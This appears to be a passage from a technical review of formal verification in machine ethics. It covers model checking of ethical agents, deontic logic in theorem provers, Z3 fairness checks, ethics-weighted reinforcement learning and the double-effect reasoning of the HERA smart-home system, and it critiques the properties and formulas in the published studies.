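The properties have this gap because they compare only the worst violation in each plan. Similar properties would let the low-fuel aircraft land among power lines when it could have used the empty road, because both landings endanger infrastructure at rank 4 and differ only at lower ranks.

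Dennis and colleagues accurately report that when the selected plan violates a concern, every other available plan violates one that is at least as severe. They add that similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they list none. Their conclusion that the agent is certain to make the most ethical choices therefore goes beyond the four properties they report. Ethan itself does not appear to have the fault, since the aircraft returns to base as it should in their account of the scenario.

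One more property would be enough for this scenario. Only the emergency landing violates φ₃, so the verifier could check

□(B concern(φ₃) → ¬B untried_plan(return to base)).

A general version would require that, for each concern the selected plan violates, every untried plan violates either the same concern or a more serious one that the selected plan does not. The faulty agent fails this test because it selects landing, which violates φ₃, when returning to base would not. The only more serious concern that returning to base violates is φ₄, which landing also violates.

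This general version works when every concern has its own rank. When concerns share a rank, the property has to count them, and the original four properties can also reject a correct choice. For example, if one plan broke only the low-flying rule and another broke only the rule about turning right, they would tie and the agent could choose either. But choosing the first plan would violate the second property, because φ₁ is missing from that property's list. No plan in the intruder scenario violates φ₂ alone, so the problem does not arise there.

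The check also used only one set of annotations. AJPF varied whether the plans worked but not which concerns they violated, so the 54 states cover a single ethical problem. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also consider it undesirable to add beliefs to a program only for verification, because they could affect how the program runs.

### Emergency landings in every combination

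For their 2016 article, Dennis and colleagues checked the low-fuel aircraft differently. According to Dennis and Fisher, the team varied which landings were available and stated in advance what the aircraft should do. Adding the empty field to the three original landings gives 16 combinations, including one with nowhere to land. The team expected, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

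If someone had entered the ranking in reverse order, the aircraft would have followed it correctly but failed this check, because it would have landed among people instead of on the road.

However, the scenario involves only two of the four values, "do not harm people" and "do not damage property". It doesn't test how harm to animals or damage to the aircraft is ranked. The four values can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and the 12 rankings that treat harm to people as worse than damage to property would all pass, including those that treat damage to property as worse than harm to animals.

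To test the whole order, the designers would need scenarios for at least three pairs of values: people and animals, animals and the aircraft, and the aircraft and property. Dennis and Fisher aptly compare writing detailed scenarios to developing tests, since AJPF can cover every variation within a scenario only after someone has thought of the scenario.

### A consequence engine on a grid

The next program that AJPF checked began as a consequence engine that the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues had written in Python to control a real robot. The small wheeled robot tried to stop people, played by other robots, from falling into a hole. The engine simulated each possible action and scored the result.

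AJPF cannot run Python, so in 2015 Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in Java. The new version has two rules. The first simulates every available action and records what would happen to the humans and to the robot. The second keeps only the actions best for the humans, then selects the ones among them that are best for the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their version is closer to the published description of the original engine than to its code, which used weighted sums. They had the prototype working in less than a week.

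They also had to replace the physical arena, which has a potentially infinite number of states, with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two people started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had an even chance of moving towards the hole.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help. They therefore proved a weaker property for each of the two people: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen.

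Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected the property to hold for both people, because the robot should have been able to save only one if both moved towards the hole at once. But the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner of the grid, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger. The property's condition about a safe path was then false, so the second person's fall did not violate it.

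Dennis and colleagues found out how large this exception is when they exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first person never falls, while the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. So a robot can satisfy a property that sounds like a promise to rescue the second person and still lose that person in about 72% of runs. These are the grid figures that differed so much from the physical experiments.

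Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the human has a collision, the robot falls into the hole, or the robot has a collision. An action can have 16 combinations of outcomes, so four actions give

16⁴ = 65,536

cases. This is a much broader test than the intruder scenario, which had one fixed set of annotations. Dennis and colleagues did not report the number of states that AJPF explored.

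They proved that if the engine selects an action in which the human falls, the human also falls in every other action. If it selects an action in which the robot falls, then in every other action the human falls, the human has a collision or the robot falls. These properties have the same gap as the ones for the intruder. If the human will fall whatever the robot does, an engine that needlessly drives the robot into the hole as well would satisfy both.

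The engine also looks only one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues note that it cannot detect when an action leads to a situation where every remaining option is unethical. A robot with this engine could block one storeroom exit even though it would soon have to lock the other. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, a restriction Dennis and collaborators later removed in another system.

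### Asimov's laws over two and three tasks

Rebuilding the engine had shown how hard it is to extract an accurate model of ethical decisions from a larger Python program. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote their 2019 robot's decision module with a new Python library for BDI agents. A translator turns code written with the library into a form that AJPF can run. To make this translation possible, they restricted what programmers can write. For example, the action part of a rule cannot contain loops or "if" statements.

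The robot chooses between tasks, each of which is a place to walk to. If a person is heading for danger, a planner adds places where the robot could intercept them. The module uses Asimov's laws to compare tasks two at a time:

1. The better task keeps the person further from danger.
2. If the tasks tie, the better one takes the robot closer to the place where the person told it to go.
3. If they still tie, the better one keeps the robot further from danger.
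4. If they tie on all three laws, the module prefers a shorter walk when the person is close to danger and a longer wait at the interception point when the person is not.

Two tasks tie under a law if both meet its threshold. For instance, the module does not distinguish between two tasks that both keep the person well away from danger.

A model checker cannot try every possible distance, so the verification environment skips the distances and supplies the results of the comparisons. For each pair of tasks and each law, it tries "the first is better", "the second is better" and "neither is better". For walking distances and waiting times, which never tie, it tries both possible results.

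Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each law:

- First law: the selected task never puts the person in more danger than another task would.
- Second law: if another task takes the robot closer to the place it was sent to, the selected task is safer for the person.
- Third law: if another task is safer for the robot, the selected task is either safer for the person or closer to the place the robot was sent to.

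Together, these properties cover what the earlier ones missed, because the selected task can be worse under one law only if it is better under a more important one. A robot that needlessly put itself in danger would fail the third property even when nothing could make the person safer. The list has no property for the final tie-break.

Some of the formulas printed in the article do not match these descriptions. Bremner and colleagues explain the symbol ≺ as "is preferable to", but on that reading the formula for the first law reverses the two tasks and would fail whenever the robot chose the safer task for the person. The formula for the third law swaps the person's danger with the robot's. The mistakes are probably only in the printed version, since AJPF reported success on the first law, but they show how easily someone can write down the wrong property. A wrong property can also pass verification.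 The printed formula for the third law would hold for any module that obeyed the first law, because its condition would never be met.

With two tasks, AJPF confirmed each property in under a minute. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week.

### Inconsistent rankings

Part of the trouble with three tasks is that the environment filled in each comparison independently. Three tasks make three pairs, and each pair has three possible results, so one law gives

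3 × 3 × 3 = 27

combinations. Only 13 of these are consistent rankings: six with no ties, six with one tie and one in which all three tasks tie. Among the other 14 are two cycles, such as task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3 and task 3 beating task 1.

The first check included all 27. When the comparisons form a cycle, no task beats all the others, so the module selects nothing. The three properties then hold automatically, because they only restrict what the robot may select. A controller that never selected anything would pass all three. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a fourth property requiring the robot to eventually select some task, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample.

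They then restricted the environment by requiring each comparison to be transitive, so that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, task 1 must also be better than task 3. They required the same of the overall order. With these restrictions, AJPF confirmed all four properties for three tasks, and the last one took about three days. The results for the three laws were:

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, restricted |
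|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States explored | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The restriction on each law removes eight of the 27 combinations, but six of the remaining 19 are still inconsistent. In these six, one task is better than another, yet both tie with the third. The robot's thresholds cannot produce this pattern, because two tasks tie only if both are good enough. If two tasks both tie with the third, all three are good enough and so tie with one another.

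The thresholds can produce only ten of the 27 combinations. Bremner and colleagues assume that no two tasks have exactly the same distance, so tasks can tie at the top of a ranking but never at the bottom. Using only these ten would have made the search smaller without omitting anything the robot could encounter, as long as no two distances are equal.

The restrictions also need support, because a proof that assumes consistent rankings does not apply to a robot whose comparisons are inconsistent. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the comparison functions are consistent under basic assumptions about objects in space. They also describe a method that creates both the environment for AJPF and a monitor for the working robot from a single statement of the assumptions. If the monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the system can react to being in an unverified state.

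Bremner and colleagues believe their robot is the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario. AJPF checked only the decision module, not the simulation that predicts distances or the planner that proposes places to intercept the person. For that module, AJPF checked a translation rather than the Python code that ran on the robot.

### More than three options

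Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is sufficient because the planner adds three tasks when a person is heading for danger. But the module compares these with the tasks it already has, and in the trials with people at risk it compared five. A direct check of five tasks would be far larger, as the possible results under the three laws show:

| Tasks | Pairs | All combinations of results | Consistent rankings only |
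|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 19,683 | 2,197 |
| 4 | 6 | 387,420,489 | 421,875 |
| 5 | 10 | about 206 trillion | 158,340,421 |

These figures leave out the final tie-break, which adds more. A faster computer would not help for long. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of consistent rankings, the 64-hour check would take about 17 months with four tasks. The growth would probably be steeper, since going from two tasks to three multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the running time by about 5,000.

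Some of this growth comes from comparing tasks in pairs. The 2015 check of the consequence engine labelled each action separately, so a fifth action would have multiplied its 65,536 cases by only 16. Separate labels also cannot produce a cycle in the ranking, because the engine computes the ranking from them. Labelling actions separately suits values that a plan either violates or does not, as in Ethan. The 2019 robot compares distances, so a verifier would first have to sort these into a few bands.

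A short argument by hand might make the larger check unnecessary. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task. Adding more tasks does not change the result between any two of them, so the properties for the three laws should carry over from two tasks to any number. Checking that the robot eventually selects something takes more than two tasks, because a cycle needs at least three. But when every pair has a winner, any longer cycle includes three tasks that form a cycle themselves. So if no three tasks can form a cycle, some task must beat all the rest. The argument covers only the selection rule, so someone would still have to show that the code applies the rule correctly to lists of any length.

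Checking a program directly takes more time and memory than checking a simplified model. Bremner and colleagues point out that they used the extra time and memory without getting the usual benefit, since AJPF was checking a translation of the robot's code. They also suggest building a model checker for Python, or running the robot's code in a version of Python that works on the Java virtual machine.

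Designers can also keep the agent small. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture in which a BDI agent makes the main decisions and machine learning is confined to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. This gives AJPF less to search, but designers still have to assure the learned components in some other way.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop whose participants included Dennis and Fisher. They write that explicit, rule-based systems are often easier to verify, while learned systems are typically easier to scale. They note that attempts to combine the two still face reliability problems, and they consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general unresolved.

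Several of the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe combine proofs with monitors that watch the running system. In one, a robotic arm for catching space debris has 20 formal requirements. When engineers deliberately introduced faults, the monitors detected them. The experiments also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

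## Proofs from theorem provers, solvers and learned policies

Model checking works through the possible runs of a program, so it needs a program and a finite number of cases. Deduction needs neither, because a theorem prover starts from axioms and applies rules of inference until it reaches the property. The property then holds wherever the axioms are true, even in infinitely many cases. The argument extending the 2019 robot's properties from two tasks to any number is also a deduction, though one done by hand.

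A solver answers the same question by searching for a counterexample. An engineer gives it the axioms and the negation of the property, and the solver looks for a way to make them all true at once. If it finds one, the axioms allow the property to fail. If it reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable, the property follows from the axioms.

As Drechsler and Plump note, such a proof holds only relative to the chosen specification and model of the world. Contradictory axioms are especially bad because every property follows from them, including both "the robot is safe" and "the robot is not safe". Nothing can make all the axioms true, so no counterexample can exist.

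### Mechanised deontic logic

Most of this work uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Oφ means that φ is obligatory, and Pφ, short for ¬O¬φ, means that φ is permitted. In standard deontic logic, Oφ holds if φ is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which everyone does what they should.

In *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005), Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello argued that machine-checked proofs could establish whether a robot's action is permissible or obligatory. They used the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which an agent's obligations depend on which of its actions lead to the best outcomes. Murakami had already supplied axioms for this logic. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), Dyoub and Lisi report that Arkoudas and colleagues recast these axioms as a system of natural deduction,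 in which a proof can make temporary assumptions, and implemented it in the theorem prover Athena.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that lets designers change the logic if their first choice turns out to be unsuitable. It describes each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties as well as objects. One such description takes about 30 lines. Existing tools for higher-order logic can then work with the deontic logic, including the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and its model finder Nitpick, which searches for situations that make a set of formulas true.

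### A duty to erase data

Benzmüller and colleagues test two logics on an example from the European Union's data protection law. In the example, a company must process personal data lawfully. If it processes data unlawfully, it must erase that data. An agreement with the customer obliges it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. The company has unlawfully processed data about a man called Peter.

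Leaving out the condition that the law protects Peter's data, which is true throughout the example, the standard version is:

1. O lawful
2. ¬lawful → O erase
3. O(lawful → ¬erase)
4. ¬lawful

Lines 1 and 3 imply that the company ought to keep the data, and lines 2 and 4 imply that it ought to erase the data. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that excludes conflicting duties, so Isabelle/HOL proves a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proves a duty to kill Mary, whom none of the rules mention. Dropping the axiom would not help, because the company would have to both keep and erase Peter's data in an ideal world. No such world can exist, so every statement is vacuously true in all ideal worlds and therefore counts as a duty.

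The second logic, Åqvist's System E, makes obligations conditional. It writes ○(ψ/φ) to mean that ψ is true in the best of the worlds where φ is true. The rules become:

1. ○(lawful)
2. ○(erase / ¬lawful)
3. ○(¬erase / lawful)

Nitpick finds a situation that fits these rules and the unlawful processing, so they are consistent. It also finds one in which nobody has a duty to kill Mary. System E can therefore express what people ought to do after breaking a rule, which Ethan's ranked list could not do directly.

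A program using System E can still get the wrong answer if its query omits a relevant fact. In the best worlds overall, the company processes Peter's data lawfully and keeps them, so the unconditional obligation is to keep the data, even after the company has processed them unlawfully. To get the right answer about what to do with the data, the query has to include the unlawful processing as a condition.

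### Moral theories as axioms

LogiKEy can also handle whole moral theories. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must accept that all other agents have the same right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, defining a right as an obligation on everyone else not to interfere:

RightTo(a, φ) = O(∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, φ(a))).

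They proved that Gewirth's conclusion follows from their premises, and the provers helped them find and repair some minor faults in his argument. Critics have long objected to the step from what an agent necessarily values to what anyone ought to do. In the formal proof, this step depends on an axiom about goodness, so critics can now direct their objection at that axiom.

An encoding can also have consequences its designers did not intend. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) formalises five moral principles and proposes general properties for testing them. One property requires a principle to treat two plans alike if they end in the same state.

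Limarga and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building that catches fire. If the robot evacuates the staff first, the fire does more damage, but if it fights the fire first, people get hurt. Their harm-avoidance principle works like the Asimovian one that ruled out all three landings for the low-fuel aircraft, and it permits no plan when both harms count. They also consider safety first and damage second under a different principle, which leaves two plans. Both evacuate the staff first and then put out the fire.

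### Fairness rules for recorded decisions

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine standard deontic logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They use the Z3 solver to test data from COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and from a system that approves or refuses loans.

Some of the theorems come almost directly from the axioms. One states that a system that keeps learning will eventually lose its bias in deployment, which an axiom already assumes. Other axioms lead to false conclusions when combined. According to one, a system that relies on an external explanation tool is ethical, and according to another, an ethical system is always fair. Attaching such a tool to a biased lending program would then prove that the program is fair.

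Priya and Rao wrote five requirements for each system:

| System | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | (a) It may assess people with prior offences | Satisfied |
| COMPAS | (b) It must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | (c) It must not label people as likely reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS | (d) It must not label people who have no prior offences | Not satisfied |
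| COMPAS | (e) People it labels can eventually appeal | Satisfied |
| Loans | (a) Every applicant gets a decision | Satisfied |
| Loans | (b) Applicants who meet the credit or income threshold get a loan | Satisfied |
| Loans | (c) Similar applicants get the same outcome | Not satisfied |
| Loans | (d) Decisions must not depend on sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| Loans | (e) Refused applicants can appeal | Satisfied |

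Priya T.V. and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical. The formulas do not support this conclusion, because several of them do not match the requirements in words. The formula for COMPAS (c) is

¬P(η → σ),

where η means that the defendant is African American and σ means that the risk score is 5 or higher. By the definition of P, this is the same as O¬(η → σ). An "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the formula says that every defendant ought to be African American and ought to have a low score. The formulas for requirement (d) have the same fault in both systems. For loans, the formula says that every applicant ought to be a woman and ought to be refused. A perfectly fair lender would fail this test.

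For COMPAS (b), the printed algorithm gives Z3 no rules for what "obligatory" means, so the solver could satisfy any obligation by marking it as satisfied. Priya and Rao's worked proof leaves out the "obligatory" operator, which turns the requirement into a plain statement about the data. However, the data field meant to show that an assessment took place records whether the person reoffended. The requirement therefore fails if even one defendant who is not African American did not reoffend.

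Two of the successes are equally uninformative. Under loan requirement (a), the system must either approve or not approve each application, which no system could fail to do. For loan requirement (e), the encoding counts every refused applicant as able to appeal.

Loan requirement (c) is a better test, since it compares people with similar credit scores and incomes. But a lender with a strict cut-off would normally fail it too, because people just above the cut-off are similar to people just below it. Priya and Rao attribute the failure to a disparity between men and women, although the formula does not mention gender.

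Finding out whether an attribute affects a decision requires changing only that attribute and running the system again. Priya and Rao define fairness in a similar way elsewhere in their framework, but this test can't be run on recorded decisions. They acknowledge that they checked example datasets rather than the models' weights or training, and they make no claim about deployed systems.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

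Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, also use Z3, this time to check the rules themselves. Their July 2026 framework is for research systems that look for signs of mental illness in people's financial data, such as higher spending during a manic episode. It has these rules:

1. Consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is well informed and agrees voluntarily.
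2. Once a participant withdraws, their consent is invalid from then on.
3. The system must not collect or use data without valid consent.
4. The system must not collect identifying information unless the research needs it.
5. A responsible system is fair, reduces bias and does not discriminate.

Under a further condition, an oversight agent is ethical only if every system it supervises follows all five rules. This agent exists only as a concept.

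Z3 found that the rules were consistent and produced an example that satisfied them. In the example, the system collected and used no data, nobody withdrew and the agent supervised nothing. This is vacuous satisfaction, because a rule of the form "if the system collects data, consent is valid" is true whenever the system collects no data. The 2019 robot's first three properties had the same weakness.

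Adedeji and colleagues therefore tested specific scenarios. For each rule, they described a violation, such as collecting data without valid consent, and used Z3 to check whether it could occur under the rules. They ran the same checks for an ethical agent supervising a system that breaks the rules. Z3 reported every violating scenario as unsatisfiable. It also confirmed that the rules allow a case in which the system collects data and meets every requirement.

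Testing only for violations is not enough, because contradictory rules make every case impossible and so would pass every test. The first consistency check excludes contradictory rules, but rules that banned all data collection would be consistent and would still exclude every violation involving collection. Only the permitted case shows that the rules allow the research.

More scenarios would have exposed gaps. Rule 5 applies only to a system that counts as responsible, and no rule requires a system to be responsible. A system that discriminates can therefore satisfy all five rules if it does not count as responsible, and an ethical agent may supervise it. Rule 2, by contrast, is too strict, because a participant who withdraws and later wants to rejoin can never give valid consent again.

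The framework also turns obligations into hard constraints, so a breach is impossible in the model. Unlike System E, it can't express what the researchers should do after a breach. Adedeji and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on real data. They recognise that judging capacity or voluntariness may require a clinician, and that the framework does not assess whether the research's purpose is ethical.

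### Fuzzy rules for a care robot

Fuzzy logic can represent how severe a patient's condition is by giving the statement "the condition is severe" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Dyoub and Lisi apply it to a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition, and nine combinations of these ratings determine the risk of physical harm. If the risk is low, the robot accepts her refusal. If it is medium, the robot tries again later, and if it is high, immediately.

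Dyoub and Lisi verified the rules by translating them into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens move from the conditions of a rule to its conclusion. They looked for missing links between rules, contradictions, loops and redundant rules, and found none.

A validation step compared the rules with a reference model built with medical experts. It showed that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and had no rule that used them. The rules had still passed every structural check, because those checks only examine how the rules fit together.

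Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts and ran two numerical tests. Each rule has a certainty factor, and the truth of its conclusion is the lowest truth among its conditions multiplied by that factor. In the first test, "severe illness" had a truth of 0.9 and "bad mental condition" had 0.8. The rule's certainty was 0.9, so "high risk" came out at

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

which passed the experts' threshold of 0.70.

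In the second test, the robot should have decided to try again later, also with a truth value above 0.70. Dyoub and Lisi report a result of 0.64 and conclude that their model contains errors. Their calculation omits the last rule's certainty factor of 0.80, which lowers the result to 0.512.

The fault may be in the reference model. The conclusion in this test depends on two rules in sequence, each with a certainty of 0.80, so even completely true inputs would give a result of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reference model uses the same certainty factors, so it would fail its own test. Either the factors or the threshold would have to change before the test could assess the robot. So far, Dyoub and Lisi have implemented only the module that calculates risk.

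### Learned policies and the optimum

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and collects rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives a method for designing the rewards so that the best policy puts ethics first. The agent has one reward for its own task and another for ethical behaviour. The method finds a weight for the ethical reward large enough that every optimal policy is as ethical as possible and, within that limit, does the task as well as possible.

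Suppose a delivery robot can learn one of two policies. The reckless one scores 10 points for the task and 0 for ethics, while the careful one scores 7 and 2. If w is the ethical weight, their totals are 10 and 7 + 2w, so the careful policy is optimal when w is above 1.5. This resembles writing Ethan's ranking as weights. If the careful policy scored only one ten-millionth of a point more than the reckless one on ethics, w would have to be above 30 million for it to be optimal.

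The guarantee covers the optimal policy, which the robot may not learn. At a weight of 2, the careful policy scores 11 and the reckless one 10, so training that reached 90% of the best possible score could produce the reckless policy. A larger weight widens the gap but does not guarantee that training will find the optimal policy.

Q-learning, a standard method, is guaranteed to converge on the optimum if the number of states is finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. But real training stops after a limited time, and the guarantee does not generally extend to neural networks. The method also depends on the ethical reward expressing the right values and on the robot working in the same environment it trained in.

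Ethical Markov decision processes and Svegliato and colleagues' ethically compliant planner calculate a policy from a known model. This avoids the problem of incomplete training, but someone has to supply an accurate model.

Another option is to check a policy after training. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) shows that model checkers can work with deontic rules, using a model that divides an autonomous system's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) applies such checks to learned behaviour. Its logic belongs to the same family as the one that Arkoudas and colleagues mechanised. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses deontic logic for the obligations of autonomous vehicles.

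Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies an existing policy to meet them. They argue that stating obligations as formulas makes trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas demonstrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and on finite models that they describe as accurate abstractions of neural networks' policies. A result for one of these models applies to the network only if the model is accurate, because the network might act differently in a state that the model represents badly.

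In this logic, an agent's obligations depend on what its best strategies would achieve. A poorly trained agent can therefore have the right obligations and still break them, so checking its obligations does not replace checking its policy.

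## A smart home that would not evacuate, and rules that change with context

A program can apply its ethical rules correctly and still do something nobody wanted. Dennis and Fisher found an example while developing software for a smart home, which could turn on the lights and evacuate the occupants. If there was a fire at night, the software would not evacuate anyone. People needed the lights to find their way out, but the lights used a little electricity, which the software counted as bad, and its ethical theory forbade using anything bad as a means to something good.

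### The principle of double effect

The theory was the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad effects. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that the dose may shorten the patient's life. The principle can permit this, because the morphine would relieve the pain even if it did not hasten death. It does not permit the doctor to end the pain by killing the patient, because the death would then be the means of relief.

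In Dennis and Fisher's version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good on balance.

They took these from Bentzen's *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas* (2016), which reduces the principle to a logical formula and applies it to a dilemma from Alan Winfield's work with robots. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) separately formalises the principle in several versions of increasing strength.

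### But-for causes in HERA

The smart home's software is a new implementation of HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present HERA as a library for judging the same situation by several ethical principles. They argue that an action is likely to be acceptable to more people if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the principles disagree.

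For double effect, the designers write a model with six parts:

- actions that the agent can take
- background facts, such as whether there is a fire
- consequences
- mechanisms, which are rules giving the conditions for each consequence
- utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad things are
- intentions, which list the consequences each action aims at.

The mechanisms may not run in a circle, so the program can work out every consequence from the chosen action and the background facts.

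HERA uses but-for causation to decide whether one thing is a means to another. In a given situation, x is a but-for cause of y if both are true and y would be false if x were false. The program tests this by setting x to false and recalculating everything that depends on it. If x is a consequence, the program also removes the mechanism for x, which would otherwise make x true again.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) illustrates the test with someone who presses a light switch to read a book. If the person had not pressed the switch, the light would be off and they could not read, so pressing it is a but-for cause of reading. The light being on is also a cause, because when the program leaves the switch pressed but sets the light to off, the person can't read.

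### A fire at night

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the smart home's model. Its mechanisms are:

- lights on := turn lights on
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
- people safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

The symbol := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The printed model has no mechanism for danger, but Dennis (2023) supplies one in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*: a fire puts the house in danger.

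The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they use resources, and 10 to people being safe. It gives no other utilities, so the rest can count as 0. The goal of an evacuation attempt is for people to leave the house, and the goal of turning on the lights is for the lights to be on.

During a fire at night, the home has four options:

| Option | What happens | Total utility |
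|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 |

A program that maximised utility would choose the last option, but double effect rules out all four. The first three fail because their totals are not above zero. Dennis and Fisher explain that the last fails because it uses a bad means. The lights have negative utility, and they are a but-for cause of the rescue because without them people could not see to leave and would not be safe.

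### Testing all five conditions

The bad means is only one of the problems in the printed model. For the option of turning on the lights and evacuating, the conditions give these results:

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action not bad in itself | Pass | Both actions have utility 0 |
| No bad consequence intended | Fail | The home intends the lights to be on, at −1 |
| Some good consequence intended | Fail | The intended consequences have utilities of −1 and 0 |
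| No bad means | Fail | The lights, at −1, are a means to safety, at 10 |
| Good on balance | Pass | The total is 9 |

The home intends nothing good because the evacuation aims at people leaving, which has no utility of its own, and the list of intentions does not include their safety. This would also block an evacuation in daylight, even though nobody would need the lights and the total would be 10. Since Dennis and Fisher present the refusal as a consequence of needing the lights, they may have lost an intention when they simplified the model.

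Dennis's 2023 slides on the same case mention only two of the conditions, a positive balance and no intended harm. They also assign leaving the house a utility of −1. With that value, the home would again refuse to evacuate in daylight, because leaving would be a bad consequence that the home both intends and uses as a means to safety.

Dennis and Fisher's formula for the condition on bad intentions also has a slip. Their text says every intended consequence must have a utility of at least 0, as in the original by Lindner and colleagues, but the formula requires more than 0. Even a harmless aim with a utility of 0, such as people leaving, would therefore count against an action.

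### Moving the cost of electricity

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to repair the model by treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. This means adding the mechanism

electricity used := lights on,

giving "electricity used" a utility of −1 and setting "lights on" to 0. If the program then supposes that the home used no electricity, it leaves the lights on, and people still escape. The use of electricity is no longer a means to the rescue.

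The repair also removes the bad intention, since the lights being on now has a utility of 0. But the home still intends nothing good, so the evacuation remains impermissible until someone adds safety to its intentions:

| Condition | As printed | Electricity as a side effect | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not bad in itself | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No bad consequence intended | Fail | Pass | Pass |
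| Some good consequence intended | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No bad means | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Good on balance | Pass | Pass | Pass |

These results use the wording of the condition on bad intentions. Under the stricter formula, it would fail in all three versions.

The repair changes the verdict even though the house is the same and its lights use as much electricity and cost as much as before. A more detailed model could reverse the verdict again, because electricity makes a bulb shine and is therefore one of the causes of people being able to see. The repair is more convincing if the bad consequence is the electricity bill, which comes after the light and doesn't help anyone escape.

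The same change could excuse actions that the principle should forbid. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tells its owner, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie keeps him healthy by making him exercise. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health 5, and HERA forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. If a designer moved the −1 to a new consequence, "Mr Smith has been deceived", HERA would permit the lie. Most people would accept the change for the lights and reject it for the lie, but HERA's test treats the two cases the same way.

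Another response is to question whether using electricity should count as bad in this sense. The traditional principle concerns evils such as a person's death, while HERA puts evils and ordinary costs on one scale. The condition on means then rules out even the smallest cost as a means, however great the benefit, so the home would not save a thousand people if doing so required a penny's worth of electricity for the lights. The same condition would forbid an ambulance to burn fuel on the way to a patient if the designers modelled burning fuel as a cost.

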